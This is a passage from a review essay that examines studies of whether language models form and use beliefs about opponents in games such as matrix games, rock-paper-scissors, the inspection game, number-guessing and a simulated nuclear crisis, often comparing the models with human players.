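The main problem is that these games hardly require an opponent model. In the example prompt, the model gets 4.2 or 4.4 points for A and 9.6 or 7.9 for B, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew every payoff at random between 0 and 10, so about half of the games have a move that is better whatever the opponent does. If they also drew the opponents' probabilities uniformly, as in the probing experiments, a player who ignored the opponent and chose the move with the higher average payoff would get about 87% of the improvement that the best response offers over random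 choice. Llama could therefore have recovered about four-fifths of what it lost without knowing anything about its opponent.

Llama's preference for the letter A explains some of the loss. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response to its internal belief, but when B was the best response, its probabilities for B were lower and varied widely. It still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

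The researchers then wrote the probe's estimate into the prompt. This changed the models' move probabilities considerably and reduced Llama's preference for A, but did not consistently raise payoffs. By contrast, GPT-5.4 improved greatly when Xie and colleagues gave it an opponent's true belief. GPT-5.4 could reason before it answered, while these models had to weight the payoffs by the opponent's probabilities and compare the totals without writing anything down.

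Another result may be weaker evidence than it seems that models can play well without identifying their opponent. In the hardest version of the opponent-type task, with payoffs included in the prompt, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it responded directly to the record of moves. But in this version the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, and in the example prompt both opponent types have an equilibrium that mixes the two moves. Against such an opponent, A and B earn the same on average, so neither is a mistake. If most of the games were like this, the 94% is very weak evidence that Llama played well.

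### Asking for the belief and the move separately

*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tests whether models act on their beliefs, without using probes. The researchers had three older open models, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B, play five small games with hidden information, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. At each decision, the model chose a move and then, in a separate request, stated its belief about what the opponent was hiding. The researchers checked whether the move was a best response to that belief.

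The models passed this check 39% to 53% of the time. Random moves would have passed 36% to 38% of the time, because the games offer few moves and several may be equally good. In games where the models usually varied their moves with the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo was 4 points below chance. Equilibrium play depends on the situation in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. In 10 of these, the model's move never varied with the situation.

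This is weak evidence that the models ignored their beliefs, because the two prompts described different situations. The belief prompt assumed an opponent that nobody could exploit, while the move prompt did not describe the opponent. The stated beliefs were also poor. On average, they were further from the correct beliefs for an equilibrium opponent than the starting probabilities were, so a model that followed them could still have played badly.

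*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence, though from an unusual model, Jev, which returns a probability for each option and writes no reasoning. The researchers gave Jev one-shot games with three moves per player and told it that its opponent was rational. In 90 of the games, the move with the highest average payoff was not the best response to a rational opponent's move.

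| Task in these 90 games | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Choose a move | 33% |
| Predict the opponent's move, in a separate request | 90% |
| Choose a move, with Jev's own prediction in the prompt | 94% |
| Choose a move, with the opponent's actual move in the prompt | 97–99% |

Jev chose the right move in 32% of cases where its separate prediction was correct and in 35% of cases where it was wrong. It could evidently make the prediction, but this had no visible effect on its choice until the researchers wrote the prediction into the prompt. Jev's choices were consistent with favouring the move with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent played at random.

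Writing the forecast down may have worked better here than in Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games because the forecast named a single move. Jev only had to compare three payoffs, with no probabilities to weigh. But the opponent had no history, so the experiment tests whether a model uses a forecast, not whether it can learn about a particular opponent.

### Models that reason before they move

The lack of written reasoning could explain many of these failures. In their main experiments, Sobotka and colleagues asked the models for only a letter, a bet or a single word in all three games, and for only an answer when asking them to state their beliefs. Qwen3 and gpt-oss can reason at length, but the probes used their activations from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning could begin.

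The researchers later repeated the tests that don't need access to activations on newer models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with written reasoning, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test and mostly lost the preference for a particular letter. The published payoff results cover only GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning. Choosing the best response to its own stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of games with two moves and 28.1% of games with three. The second gap therefore looks much smaller in this newer model, at least in very simple games, but these results don't show how much reasoning would reduce it further.

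Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tracked a reasoning model's beliefs about its opponent as it chose a move. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is a fairly small open model from 2025. It played 50 games of the prisoner's dilemma, each 30 rounds long, against each of five programs, and saw only the last ten rounds. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and measured which program it would pick from a list as its opponent and which move it would choose.

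| Opponent | Identified, before reasoning | Identified, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Copies the model's last move (tit-for-tat) | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

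The gap between belief and action was clearest against the program that always defects. Before reasoning, the model usually identified this program but gave defecting, the best reply, a probability of only 34%, compared with 94% after reasoning.

The other improvements are weaker evidence that the model used its beliefs. Defecting is always best against the first three programs, and against the fourth once the model has defected. A model whose reasoning simply made it more likely to defect would improve against all four, and this model improved against them even when it seldom identified the opponent. Tit-for-tat is a better test because it rewards cooperation. Overall, reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat, but the model tended to cooperate in rounds where it identified the program correctly.

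The timing also fits the idea that beliefs guide moves. Changes in the model's belief about its opponent predicted later changes in its preferred move better than the reverse. The model typically settled on which opponent it was facing 29% of the way through its reasoning against the program that always defects, and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. Its preferred move became final only at the very end. This evidence is correlational, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues leave a direct test for future work. Such a test would change the model's belief partway through the reasoning and check whether the move changed too.

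More reasoning did not always improve the model's belief about its opponent. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model settled on the wrong opponent, it had picked the right one earlier in its reasoning. This figure can make the problem look worse than it is, because a model that wavers among five options over dozens of sentences will often pick the right one at some point. Some of the errors were also unavoidable from the visible record. Once both sides have defected for ten rounds, tit-for-tat's visible record is identical to that of a program that always defects. The model could have told them apart by cooperating once and watching the reply, but it became more likely to defect as the games went on.

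## Exploiting predictable opponents, compared with people

A long series of rounds against a predictable opponent tests all the steps a player needs to turn the history of play into a higher payoff. Rock-paper-scissors suits this test because general skill hardly matters. A player who chooses at random wins a third of the rounds, and can reliably do better only by exploiting, knowingly or not, some regularity in the opponent's moves. People have also played such series, so researchers can compare them with language models on the same task.

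### How well people do

In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, Brockbank and Vul (2024) had 411 university students each play 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The students knew they would face the same opponent throughout, but not how it played.

Seven of the bots each followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, so a player who knew the pattern could win 90% of rounds. The simplest patterns depended on only one earlier move. For example, one bot copied the player's last move, and another cycled through rock, paper and scissors.

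| What the bot's next move depends on | Bots | People's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One player's last move | 4 | 58% to 67% |
| Its own last move and the last result | 2 | 40% and 41% |
| Its own last two moves and the last result | 1 | 34% |

People usually found the simple patterns early and exploited them for most of the game. Against the two bots that reacted to the last result, they improved only in the last 100 rounds, and even then they won reliably only after ties, so they seem to have learned one part of the rule. They did no better than chance against the most complex bot.

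A player can beat some of these bots by habit, for example by cycling through rock, paper and scissors against the copying bot. But a player who always cycles in the same direction, or always repeats the same move, wins only a third of rounds on average against five of the seven bots. Against a bot that also cycles, for instance, such a player is as likely to start a step behind as a step ahead, and has to notice being behind to correct it.

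The two bots that react to the last result are the most useful for detecting opponent modelling. After a win, the first repeats its move. After a loss, it plays the move that beats its last one, and after a tie, the move that loses to its last one. The second plays the move that beats its last one after a win and the move that loses to its last one after a loss, and repeats after a tie. The best replies to the two bots are never the same:

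| Your last result | Best reply to the first bot | Best reply to the second bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win | The move that beats your last one | The move that loses to your last one |
| Tie | Repeat | The move that beats your last one |
| Loss | The move that loses to your last one | Repeat |

A player that wins close to 90% of rounds against both bots must therefore have learned which one it faces. A moderate win rate is less conclusive, because a player can reach one without learning anything. For example, a player could follow every win or tie with the move that beats its last one, and every loss with the move that loses to its last one. It would win about 86% of rounds against the first bot and 46% against the second. These rates would stay the same throughout the game, so a win rate that rises over the rounds is better evidence of learning than a high average.

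### Models that outplay people

In November and December 2025, Wang and colleagues had four language models play the same 15 bots. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss 120B, an open model. Each model used its default reasoning settings and played 20 games of 300 rounds against each bot.

The study shows win rates against each bot only in graphs, but both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 clearly won more often than people. They also found the patterns in fewer rounds. Their lead over people was largest against the two bots that react to the last result. People who had enough rounds eventually reached about the same win rate as these models, so much of the models' advantage came from finding the patterns sooner. Neither people nor any of the models could exploit the most complex fixed-pattern bot.

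Unlike the others, gpt-oss 120B won less often as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not interpret the growing record of past rounds. They did not test this, though they could have done so by, for example, showing it only the latest rounds.

The other eight bots adapted to the player, each by tracking one kind of pattern in the player's moves, such as what the player tends to do after a loss. Brockbank and Vul found that people beat the bots that tracked the simplest patterns and lost to those that tracked the most complex ones. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 did better than people against all eight. Against the two hardest bots, people and gpt-oss 120B won less than a third of rounds. The other three models won only slightly more than a third, so they avoided being exploited, as random play also would have.

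The conditions favoured the models in some ways. Their prompt listed both sides' earlier moves and the results, with an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the moves and result of each round as it ended and had to remember earlier rounds. They had ten seconds to choose a move but rarely used the full time. The average game took 691 seconds, or about 2.3 seconds a round, including time spent looking at the result. The players were students taking part for course credit, and someone with a written record and a few minutes to study it might find patterns they missed. But the researchers sent each round to the model as a separate request, so it had to find the pattern again every time.

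The study is good evidence that these models can find and exploit patterns in a written record, but weaker evidence about whether they would outplay people who were trying hard.

### Describing play with short programs

Win rates do not show how the models found the patterns, so Wang and colleagues searched for short programs that predict each player's next move from the moves and results so far. They ran the search with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection.

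The search starts with a program that gives every move a probability of one third. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the current program and some earlier ones with their scores, then proposes changes. Each new program has up to ten adjustable numbers, such as how quickly old rounds lose weight in its predictions. The system fits these numbers to half of the games and checks how well the program predicts the player's moves in the other half, then swaps the halves. Programs also score better if their code has fewer operations and variables. The best programs become the starting point for more changes.

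For people and for each model, the researchers then chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. They scored programs by roughly the typical probability they assigned to the move the player actually made. The program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.49, compared with 0.33 for a random guess. The best programs found by the search predicted better than a standard model from behavioural economics and at least as well as a neural network.

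All five chosen programs have two main parts. One is a table of values, which records how much each of the player's own moves has earned. Except in the program for gpt-oss 120B, this table keeps separate values for different combinations of the two players' earlier moves. The other part is a record of the opponent's moves, and its size differs between players:

| Player | What the record counts | Numbers stored |
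| --- | --- | --- |
| People and gpt-oss 120B | The opponent's moves | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | The opponent's moves after each possible previous move | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | The opponent's moves after each possible pair of previous moves | 27 |

The size of the record matters if, for example, your opponent has played rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors. A record of how often each move was played gives each a probability of one third, which doesn't help you choose. A record of which move followed which shows that rock came after both earlier scissors. The prediction is therefore rock, so you would play paper.

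The largest record can find patterns that the second kind misses. Suppose the opponent plays each move twice in a row: rock, rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, and then the same six moves again. All three moves are again equally common. Scissors has been followed by scissors twice and by rock once, so a record that uses only the previous move predicts scissors. But the one earlier pair of scissors was followed by rock, so a record that uses the previous two moves correctly predicts rock. A larger record needs more rounds to become reliable, however, because each combination comes up less often.

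### Whether the models' opponent models are richer

Wang and colleagues conclude that the strongest language models outperform people because they keep more complex models of the opponent, but the programs don't support a claim that strong.

People cannot be relying only on how often the opponent plays each move. A bot that cycles plays all three moves equally often, so a player who knew only the frequencies would win a third of the rounds, but people won about 60%. In their program, most of this advantage must come from the table of values, which is updated to reflect which moves score well after which earlier moves. The published code uses the record of the opponent's moves to look up entries in this table and has no separate step that forecasts the opponent's next move.

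A larger record also does not fully explain the models' biggest advantage. The two bots that react to the last result choose their next moves based on what both players did, but the records in the Gemini and GPT-5.1 programs contain only the opponent's moves. These records work while the player keeps winning, because the bot then keeps changing its move in the same way, but they can fail after a tie or a loss.

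Another difference between the programs may explain more. After each round, people's program updates only the value of the move the player chose, while the models' programs also update the values of the other two moves. If the opponent shows rock, you know what paper would have earned even if you played scissors. A player who uses this information learns about three moves in every round instead of one, which could be why the strong models found patterns sooner. Since the payoffs are fixed, a table of what every move would have earned holds much the same information as a forecast of the opponent's move. The models may therefore have had better information about their opponents than people did, but mostly outside the part of the program that the study emphasises.

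The exact size of the record probably means little. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 predicted the three models' moves almost equally well, scoring at most 0.017 below the best program for each model, although GPT-5.1's record is three times as large. The program for people predicted the models' moves clearly worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs were also worse at predicting people. The difference between people and these models therefore seems real, though its nature is uncertain.

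Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that fit behaviour, not as descriptions of what happens inside a player. A literal reading would be wrong for the language models in at least one respect, because the programs update their tables after each round, while the models kept nothing between rounds except the written record. The ideas in the programs may also partly reflect the model that wrote them. It was prompted to write models of human behaviour as an expert in behavioural game theory, a field where opponent modelling is familiar. Most, but not all, of the programs that predicted well included opponent modelling.

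The human program is also an average, fitted to everyone together because most people played only one game. It could therefore hide a minority who tracked more complex patterns. The researchers expect expert players to show more sophisticated opponent modelling.

All four authors disclose that they worked for Google, which develops Gemini, during the study. This matters little for the win rates, especially as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also beat people. It matters more for the interpretation of the programs, which involved more judgement and which nobody outside Google seems to have checked.

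Even if the interpretation is right, "more complex" here means a more detailed memory of the opponent's habits. None of the programs accounts for an opponent that may be modelling the player. Tests with opponents that reason to different depths examine that kind of reasoning.

### Thinking of the right pattern

Earlier models were much worse at this game. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over ten rounds at a time against simple opponents. Some opponents never changed their move, some cycled, some responded to the model's last move, and some favoured one move 70% of the time. GPT-3 did about as well as a random player even when the opponent never changed its move. GPT-4 could learn some of the patterns and became more confident as the record grew, but it still played worse than people. Ten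 rounds provide much less evidence than 300, so the study shows only roughly how much models have improved.

*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison, testing GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against the same seven fixed-pattern bots over 300 rounds. When it gave only a move, GPT-4o did no better than chance against six of the seven. When it reasoned step by step before each move, it won between 14% and 50% of rounds against the four simplest bots.

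The researchers then added a scaffold that had GPT-4o write hypotheses about its opponent, use them to predict the next move, and keep those that predicted well. With the scaffold, GPT-4o won 74% to 77% of rounds against most of the simple bots, but had only modest success against the two that react to the result of the previous round.

GPT-4o also did worse than chance against the copying bot, which people beat easily. It often concluded that this bot played whatever beats the player's last move. A player who believes this and has just played rock will expect paper and play scissors, but the bot copies the rock and wins. A player can therefore score far below chance by acting consistently on a wrong model of the opponent.

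Cross and colleagues gave GPT-4o different kinds of help to find out where it was going wrong. When they told it the bot's rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots. It did almost as well when it had to choose the right rule from a list of seven. Neither keeping more of its own hypotheses nor sampling them more randomly helped. But when it was given a hint to watch what the opponent does after a win, a loss and a tie, its win rate rose to 67% and 72% against the two bots that react to results. GPT-4o could test a hypothesis and act on it, but its main difficulty was thinking of the right kind of pattern.

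The most complex bot was an exception. Its rule has nine conditions, and GPT-4o struggled to apply them even after reading the full description.

Cross and colleagues suggest that people may have the same difficulty, since GPT-4o with the scaffold succeeded and failed against many of the same bots as people did. The resemblance is only moderate. GPT-4o's win rate against a given bot typically differed from people's by about 20 percentage points, while the win rates of two halves of the human sample differed by about 6. The researchers also ran only three games per bot and have not yet tested whether the same hints help people.

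With no scaffold or hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did better than people against these bots. They evidently identified patterns that GPT-4o missed, perhaps because they reasoned at length before each move.

### When a habit looks like exploitation

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared people with six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. The models played 50-round games against two bots, which followed their rules 80% of the time after a win or a loss and chose at random after a tie. The table gives average wins minus losses.

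| Bot's rule | People | Six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats after a win; after a loss, plays the move that beats its last one | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| After a win, plays the move that loses to its last one; repeats after a loss | +6.4 | −6.4 |

After losing a round, many of the models switched more than 60% of the time to the move that their previous move beats. This habit happens to work against the first bot, so results from that bot alone would make the models appear better than people at exploiting an opponent. For example, a model following this habit plays scissors after losing with rock against paper. Scissors beats the first bot, which repeats paper after winning, but loses to the second bot, which switches from paper to rock.

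The models kept this habit against both bots. People adapted by repeating a winning move over 20 percentage points more often against the second bot. That bot repeats its move after a loss, so the same move will usually beat it again.

The reasoning models had no clear advantage. DeepSeek R1 did worst against the second bot, averaging 20.3 more losses than wins. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extended thinking, beat that bot, averaging 0.7 more wins than losses. Each average comes from only three games, and random play would typically produce an average about 3 away from zero. Claude's small lead could therefore easily be chance, but R1's losses are too large to be.

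The first bot is close to one of the two bots in Brockbank and Vul's study that react to the last result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did well against both of those bots, but their task was easier in some respects because they played six times as many rounds and the bots followed their rules more consistently. We therefore cannot tell from Zheng and colleagues' results how much of the newer models' success comes from better opponent modelling and how much from having more evidence.

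## Anticipating an opponent who adapts

A player who finds a fixed pattern in an opponent's moves can exploit it until the series ends. An opponent who is also learning removes this advantage, because each move the player makes helps the opponent predict the next. In Wang and colleagues' study, even the models that outplayed people did little better than chance against the two hardest adaptive bots.

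Suppose you are Even in matching pennies, and Odd expects you to repeat your last move and so shows the opposite side. If you have just shown heads, Odd will show tails, so you should show tails too. You can win every round by switching every round, but only if you consider how your last move affects Odd's next one. Odd may eventually notice the switching and start to counter it, so you need to change your pattern just before that happens. Alternatively, you can play the equilibrium strategy, which is to toss the coin.

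### An employer who learns when you shirk

In August 2026, Sohail and colleagues published a test of this skill with 251 people and 2,099 runs of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek chat model. They ran the models between August and October 2025. GPT-5 reasoned at medium effort before each move, and all four models saw only the last ten rounds.

In the first game, the person or model played 150 rounds of the inspection game as the employee. The employee earns 50 for working when the employer inspects, or for shirking when the employer doesn't, and otherwise earns nothing. The employer is a program that tracks how often the employee works, accounts for what the employee expects it to do, and adds some randomness to its choice. An employee who decided by coin toss would average 25 a round, whatever the employer did.

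| Player | Prompt | Average payoff | Rounds worked | Rounds switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | – | about 27 | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | Move only | 26.6 | 34% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | Move only | 18.5 | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Forecast first | 27.8 | 47% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | Move only | 18.0 | 1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek | Forecast first | 25.1 | 40% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Move only | 14.2 | – | – |
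| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Forecast first | 22.4 | 23% | 22% |

GPT-5 earned about as much as people, and the small difference could be due to chance. When the other models gave only a move, they did much worse than a coin toss. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in at least 95% of rounds, so the employer learned to inspect. Sohail and colleagues ran these models at a temperature of 0, a setting at which a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. That may have helped keep them stuck on one move.

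People and GPT-5 beat the coin toss by only about 2 points a round. Most of the gap between the strong and weak players therefore comes from differences in how easily the employer could predict them, rather than in how well they predicted the employer.

### What asking for a forecast changed

The "forecast first" rows show results with Social Chain-of-Thought, a prompt that asks the model to predict the opponent's next move before choosing its own. Riemer and colleagues used a version with two questions. The second restates the model's answer to the first ("Given that you predict the other player will choose Option J") and asks which option is best. The model then has to treat its forecast as settled, even if it was little better than a guess.

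The prompt raised payoffs for all three models that Sohail and colleagues tried it on. GPT-4.1 gained 9.3 points a round, but 6.5 of these only brought it up to what a coin toss would earn. Almost all of DeepSeek's gain also went to reaching that level. When the researchers checked the models' forecasts, they found that GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini worse than chance.

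The payoffs explain how Gemini earned more while forecasting so badly. The employee earns 50 only by matching the employer. When Gemini gave only a move, it earned an average of 14.2, so it matched the employer in 28% of rounds. When it also gave a forecast, it earned 22.4, so it matched in 45%. A player who always gives the right reply to its forecast earns 50 exactly when the forecast is right, so Gemini's forecasts were probably right about 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing but much better than its 28% match rate without forecasts.

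Forecasts can be worse than chance because the employer is also predicting the employee. If Gemini's forecast determines its move, an employer that anticipates the move can make the forecast wrong. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the prompt seems to have helped mainly by breaking a very predictable habit. Across the eight groups in the table, those that switched more often also tended to earn more (correlation 0.74). Only GPT-4.1 shows a gain from the forecasts themselves, and its forecasts were right only about 56% of the time.

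### What the fitted formulas describe

Sohail and colleagues also fitted formulas to the players' choices to see which kind of learning described them best. The simplest is reward learning, in which the player repeats choices that have brought high rewards and keeps no information about the opponent. In the second, the player estimates how often the employer inspects and chooses the best reply. In the third, the player also considers how their own choices affect the employer. After the player works, the employer will expect more work and be less likely to inspect, so shirking becomes more attractive.

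Let p be your forecast that the employer will not inspect, and q the probability that you think the employer gives to your working. After each round, the third formula changes the forecast to:

p + η(n − p) + κ(w − q)

Here n is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did, and w is 1 if you worked and 0 if you shirked. η sets how strongly you react to the employer's move, and κ sets how strongly you react to your own. Suppose p is 50%, q is 20%, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.1, and that you work and the employer inspects. The inspection alone would lower your forecast to 35%, but your working surprised the employer, which adds 8 points, so the new forecast is 43%.

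This third formula fitted people and GPT-5 best. When the models gave only a move, reward learning fitted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek best, while no learning formula described Gemini better than a fixed rate of working. With the forecast prompt, the third formula fitted GPT-4.1 and Gemini best, and the second fitted DeepSeek best. Sohail and colleagues conclude that the prompt led the models to reason in a more sophisticated way.

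A formula can fit a player well even if the player fails to anticipate its opponent. Gemini with the forecast prompt fitted the most sophisticated formula but earned less than it would have by tossing a coin. The best-fitting formula can also describe a player's behavior poorly. When the researchers simulated DeepSeek's play with reward learning, the simulated player worked in 66% of rounds, while the real one worked in about 1%. The third formula reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and what it earned, but it switched in 43% of rounds instead of 53%. For people, it fitted only about two standard errors better than a formula with no learning.

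### Opponents that reason to different depths

Sohail and colleagues' second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reason to three depths. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, developed the task for human players. Each program is built on the assumption that players tend to repeat their most frequent recent moves.

| Program | What it tends to play | What beats it |
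| --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning about the player | Its own recent favourite | The move that beats its favourite |
| One step | The move that beats your recent favourite | The move that your favourite beats |
| Two steps | The move that beats your expected reply to its favourite | Its own recent favourite |

For example, if the two-step program has mostly played rock, it expects you to play paper and plays scissors, so you should play rock.

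The opponent's depth stayed the same for 40 rounds. People played against all three programs in turn, while each run of a language model played against only one. Sohail and colleagues tested only GPT-5 and DeepSeek here, and they tested DeepSeek both with and without the forecast prompt.

GPT-5 scored clearly higher than people and DeepSeek against all three programs. On a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, its average score per round was about 0.11 points higher against the deepest-reasoning program than against the shallowest. People's scores fell by about 0.06, and DeepSeek's fell by about 0.47 with the ordinary prompt and 0.23 with the forecast prompt. The forecast prompt did not significantly change DeepSeek's overall score, so it seems to have helped against the deeper programs but hurt against the simplest one. It also changed which formula best fit DeepSeek's play, from one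 that adjusts to the opponent's depth to one that only tracks the opponent's moves, which is a shift toward shallower reasoning.

The employer program made some random choices, and Buergi and colleagues built random deviations into the rock-paper-scissors programs, so a player could not win every round by memorising a sequence. But each program followed one rule for all 40 rounds, and a player can learn such a rule without attributing beliefs to the program.

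This matters most for the two-step program. It starts from its own favourite move, not yours, so apart from the random deviations, its moves depend only on its own past moves. If it forgets old rounds quickly, it will tend to cycle through rock, scissors and paper, whatever you do. GPT-5 may have worked out that the program was anticipating its reply, or it may only have noticed the cycle, so its strong results against this program are weaker evidence of deep reasoning than they seem. An opponent that changed its depth during the game would be a better test.

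The fitted formulas suggest that GPT-5 identified each program's depth more accurately than people did. However, in people and in both models, the researchers found no reliable link between how often a player's fitted depth was right for the opponent and how much the player scored. They also had to leave out the 45% of rounds in which the formula gave no depth a probability above 50%.

The comparison with people has two other weaknesses. People had three seconds to choose and no written record, while GPT-5 had a record of the last ten rounds and no time limit. The people also played online, as part of a study lasting about two hours, and the formula classified only 80 of 184 (43%) as using the deepest reasoning it could measure, compared with 79% in Buergi and colleagues' laboratory experiments. The laboratory players also scored less against deeper programs, but a better-motivated group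 might have narrowed GPT-5's lead.

### Choosing a depth without any history

A player can also use general assumptions about the opponent to choose how deeply to reason. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) tested this with eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in games with no earlier rounds to learn from.

In one game, all players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so you should choose about 33. If they reason the same way and choose 33, you should choose 22. Further steps of this reasoning lead to 15 and so on down to the equilibrium of 0. The best number depends on how many steps the others take, and choosing 0 loses if they stop early.

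When the researchers stated how deeply the opponent would reason, most of the models could work out the best reply, even when that took many steps of reasoning. In the number game, many errors were arithmetic mistakes. When the models chose how many steps to reason, six of the eight most often stopped after three or four, although most could go further.

All eight models also reasoned further against another language model than against a human. For example, o3 usually stopped after two steps against a human but went straight to the equilibrium against another language model. This is sensible if people reason less deeply. But the models were applying assumptions about a type of player, and they could not check whether a particular opponent fitted the type.

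To rule out memorised solutions, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli invented a game with six unlabelled moves for each player. Several models could also follow the chain of best replies in this game, so their success did not depend on having read about it. In the published table, both players receive the same payoff for every pair of moves, so the game tests whether a model can reason about another player but not whether it can outwit one.

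### Choosing to be unpredictable

Sometimes the chain of replies has no end. In another of these games, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. If you expect the other player to request 20, your best reply is 19, but they may foresee this and request 18. The chain continues down to 11, which nobody can undercut, so the best reply to 11 is 20 and the chain starts again.

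In equilibrium, players choose a request from 15 to 20 at random, with the probabilities set so that each request earns 20 on average. For instance, the other player requests 20 5% of the time, so requesting 19 earns an average of 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20. Several models stayed within this range, but over repeated runs they nearly always chose the same one or two numbers. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 0.75, which makes a model's output more varied, hardly changed this.

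Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli interpret this as a failure to randomise. But in a game played once, always choosing 17 doesn't lower the expected payoff, because every number in the range earns the same on average against an equilibrium player and the opponent never sees the other runs. The habit would matter in a repeated game, where an opponent could learn it and request 16.

A model may also understand that it should be unpredictable but be bad at making random choices. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separates this understanding from the ability to randomize by giving models a random move that they can use or ignore. In the game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players secretly choose a horse they have not yet used, and the faster horse wins a point. Choosing at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy.

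Any fixed order is easy to exploit once the other player knows it. If your opponent always runs its horses from fastest to slowest, you can run your slowest horse first and then the rest from fastest to slowest. You lose the first round and win the other six.

Yang tested five models from the first half of 2025, running ten tournaments for each pair. He measured randomising by how often a model took the suggested horse. In the first round, taking it raises the estimated odds that the model is randomising by a factor of 4.6, and ignoring it lowers them by a factor of 2.5. A model that made its own random choices would therefore wrongly appear to be following a plan.

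The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, mostly ignored the random suggestion under every prompt. Doubao kept running its fastest horses early, even after losing that way. The stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the suggestion much more when the prompt said that random choice was the equilibrium. When the prompt told the ancient Chinese story behind the game and encouraged clever tactics, they sometimes reverted to fixed plans. In one case, o4-mini correctly guessed that random play was the equilibrium, then doubted it and looked for something more complicated.

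The strong models also randomised less against weak opponents than against one another, which is the right adjustment if the weak ones are predictable. This suggests that they were responding to how their opponents played. But Yang did not ask the models to predict their opponents' play, and ten tournaments per pair are too few to show how precisely the models adjusted.

People aren't reliably unpredictable either. In *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, a brain-imaging study of rock-paper-scissors, 46 people repeated their previous move in only 27% of rounds, compared with 33% for random play. An opponent can exploit this by playing scissors after you play rock, because you will probably switch to paper, which loses to scissors, or to scissors, which ties.

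### Forecasts in a simulated nuclear crisis

In longer games, players can build a reputation and then act against it. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and reveal their moves at the same time, would be a natural test. The best-known result comes from Cicero, a 2022 system, but Meta trained its language model on Diplomacy games and added a separate planning program. Cicero's success is therefore weak evidence of what a general-purpose model can do.

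In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had general-purpose models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. Both sides acted at the same time, so each had to anticipate the other.

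The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value of up to 1,000 points but showed the models only descriptions. The errors below are in these points. A positive bias means that opponents were more aggressive than the model forecast.

| Model | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 too low | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
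| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself.

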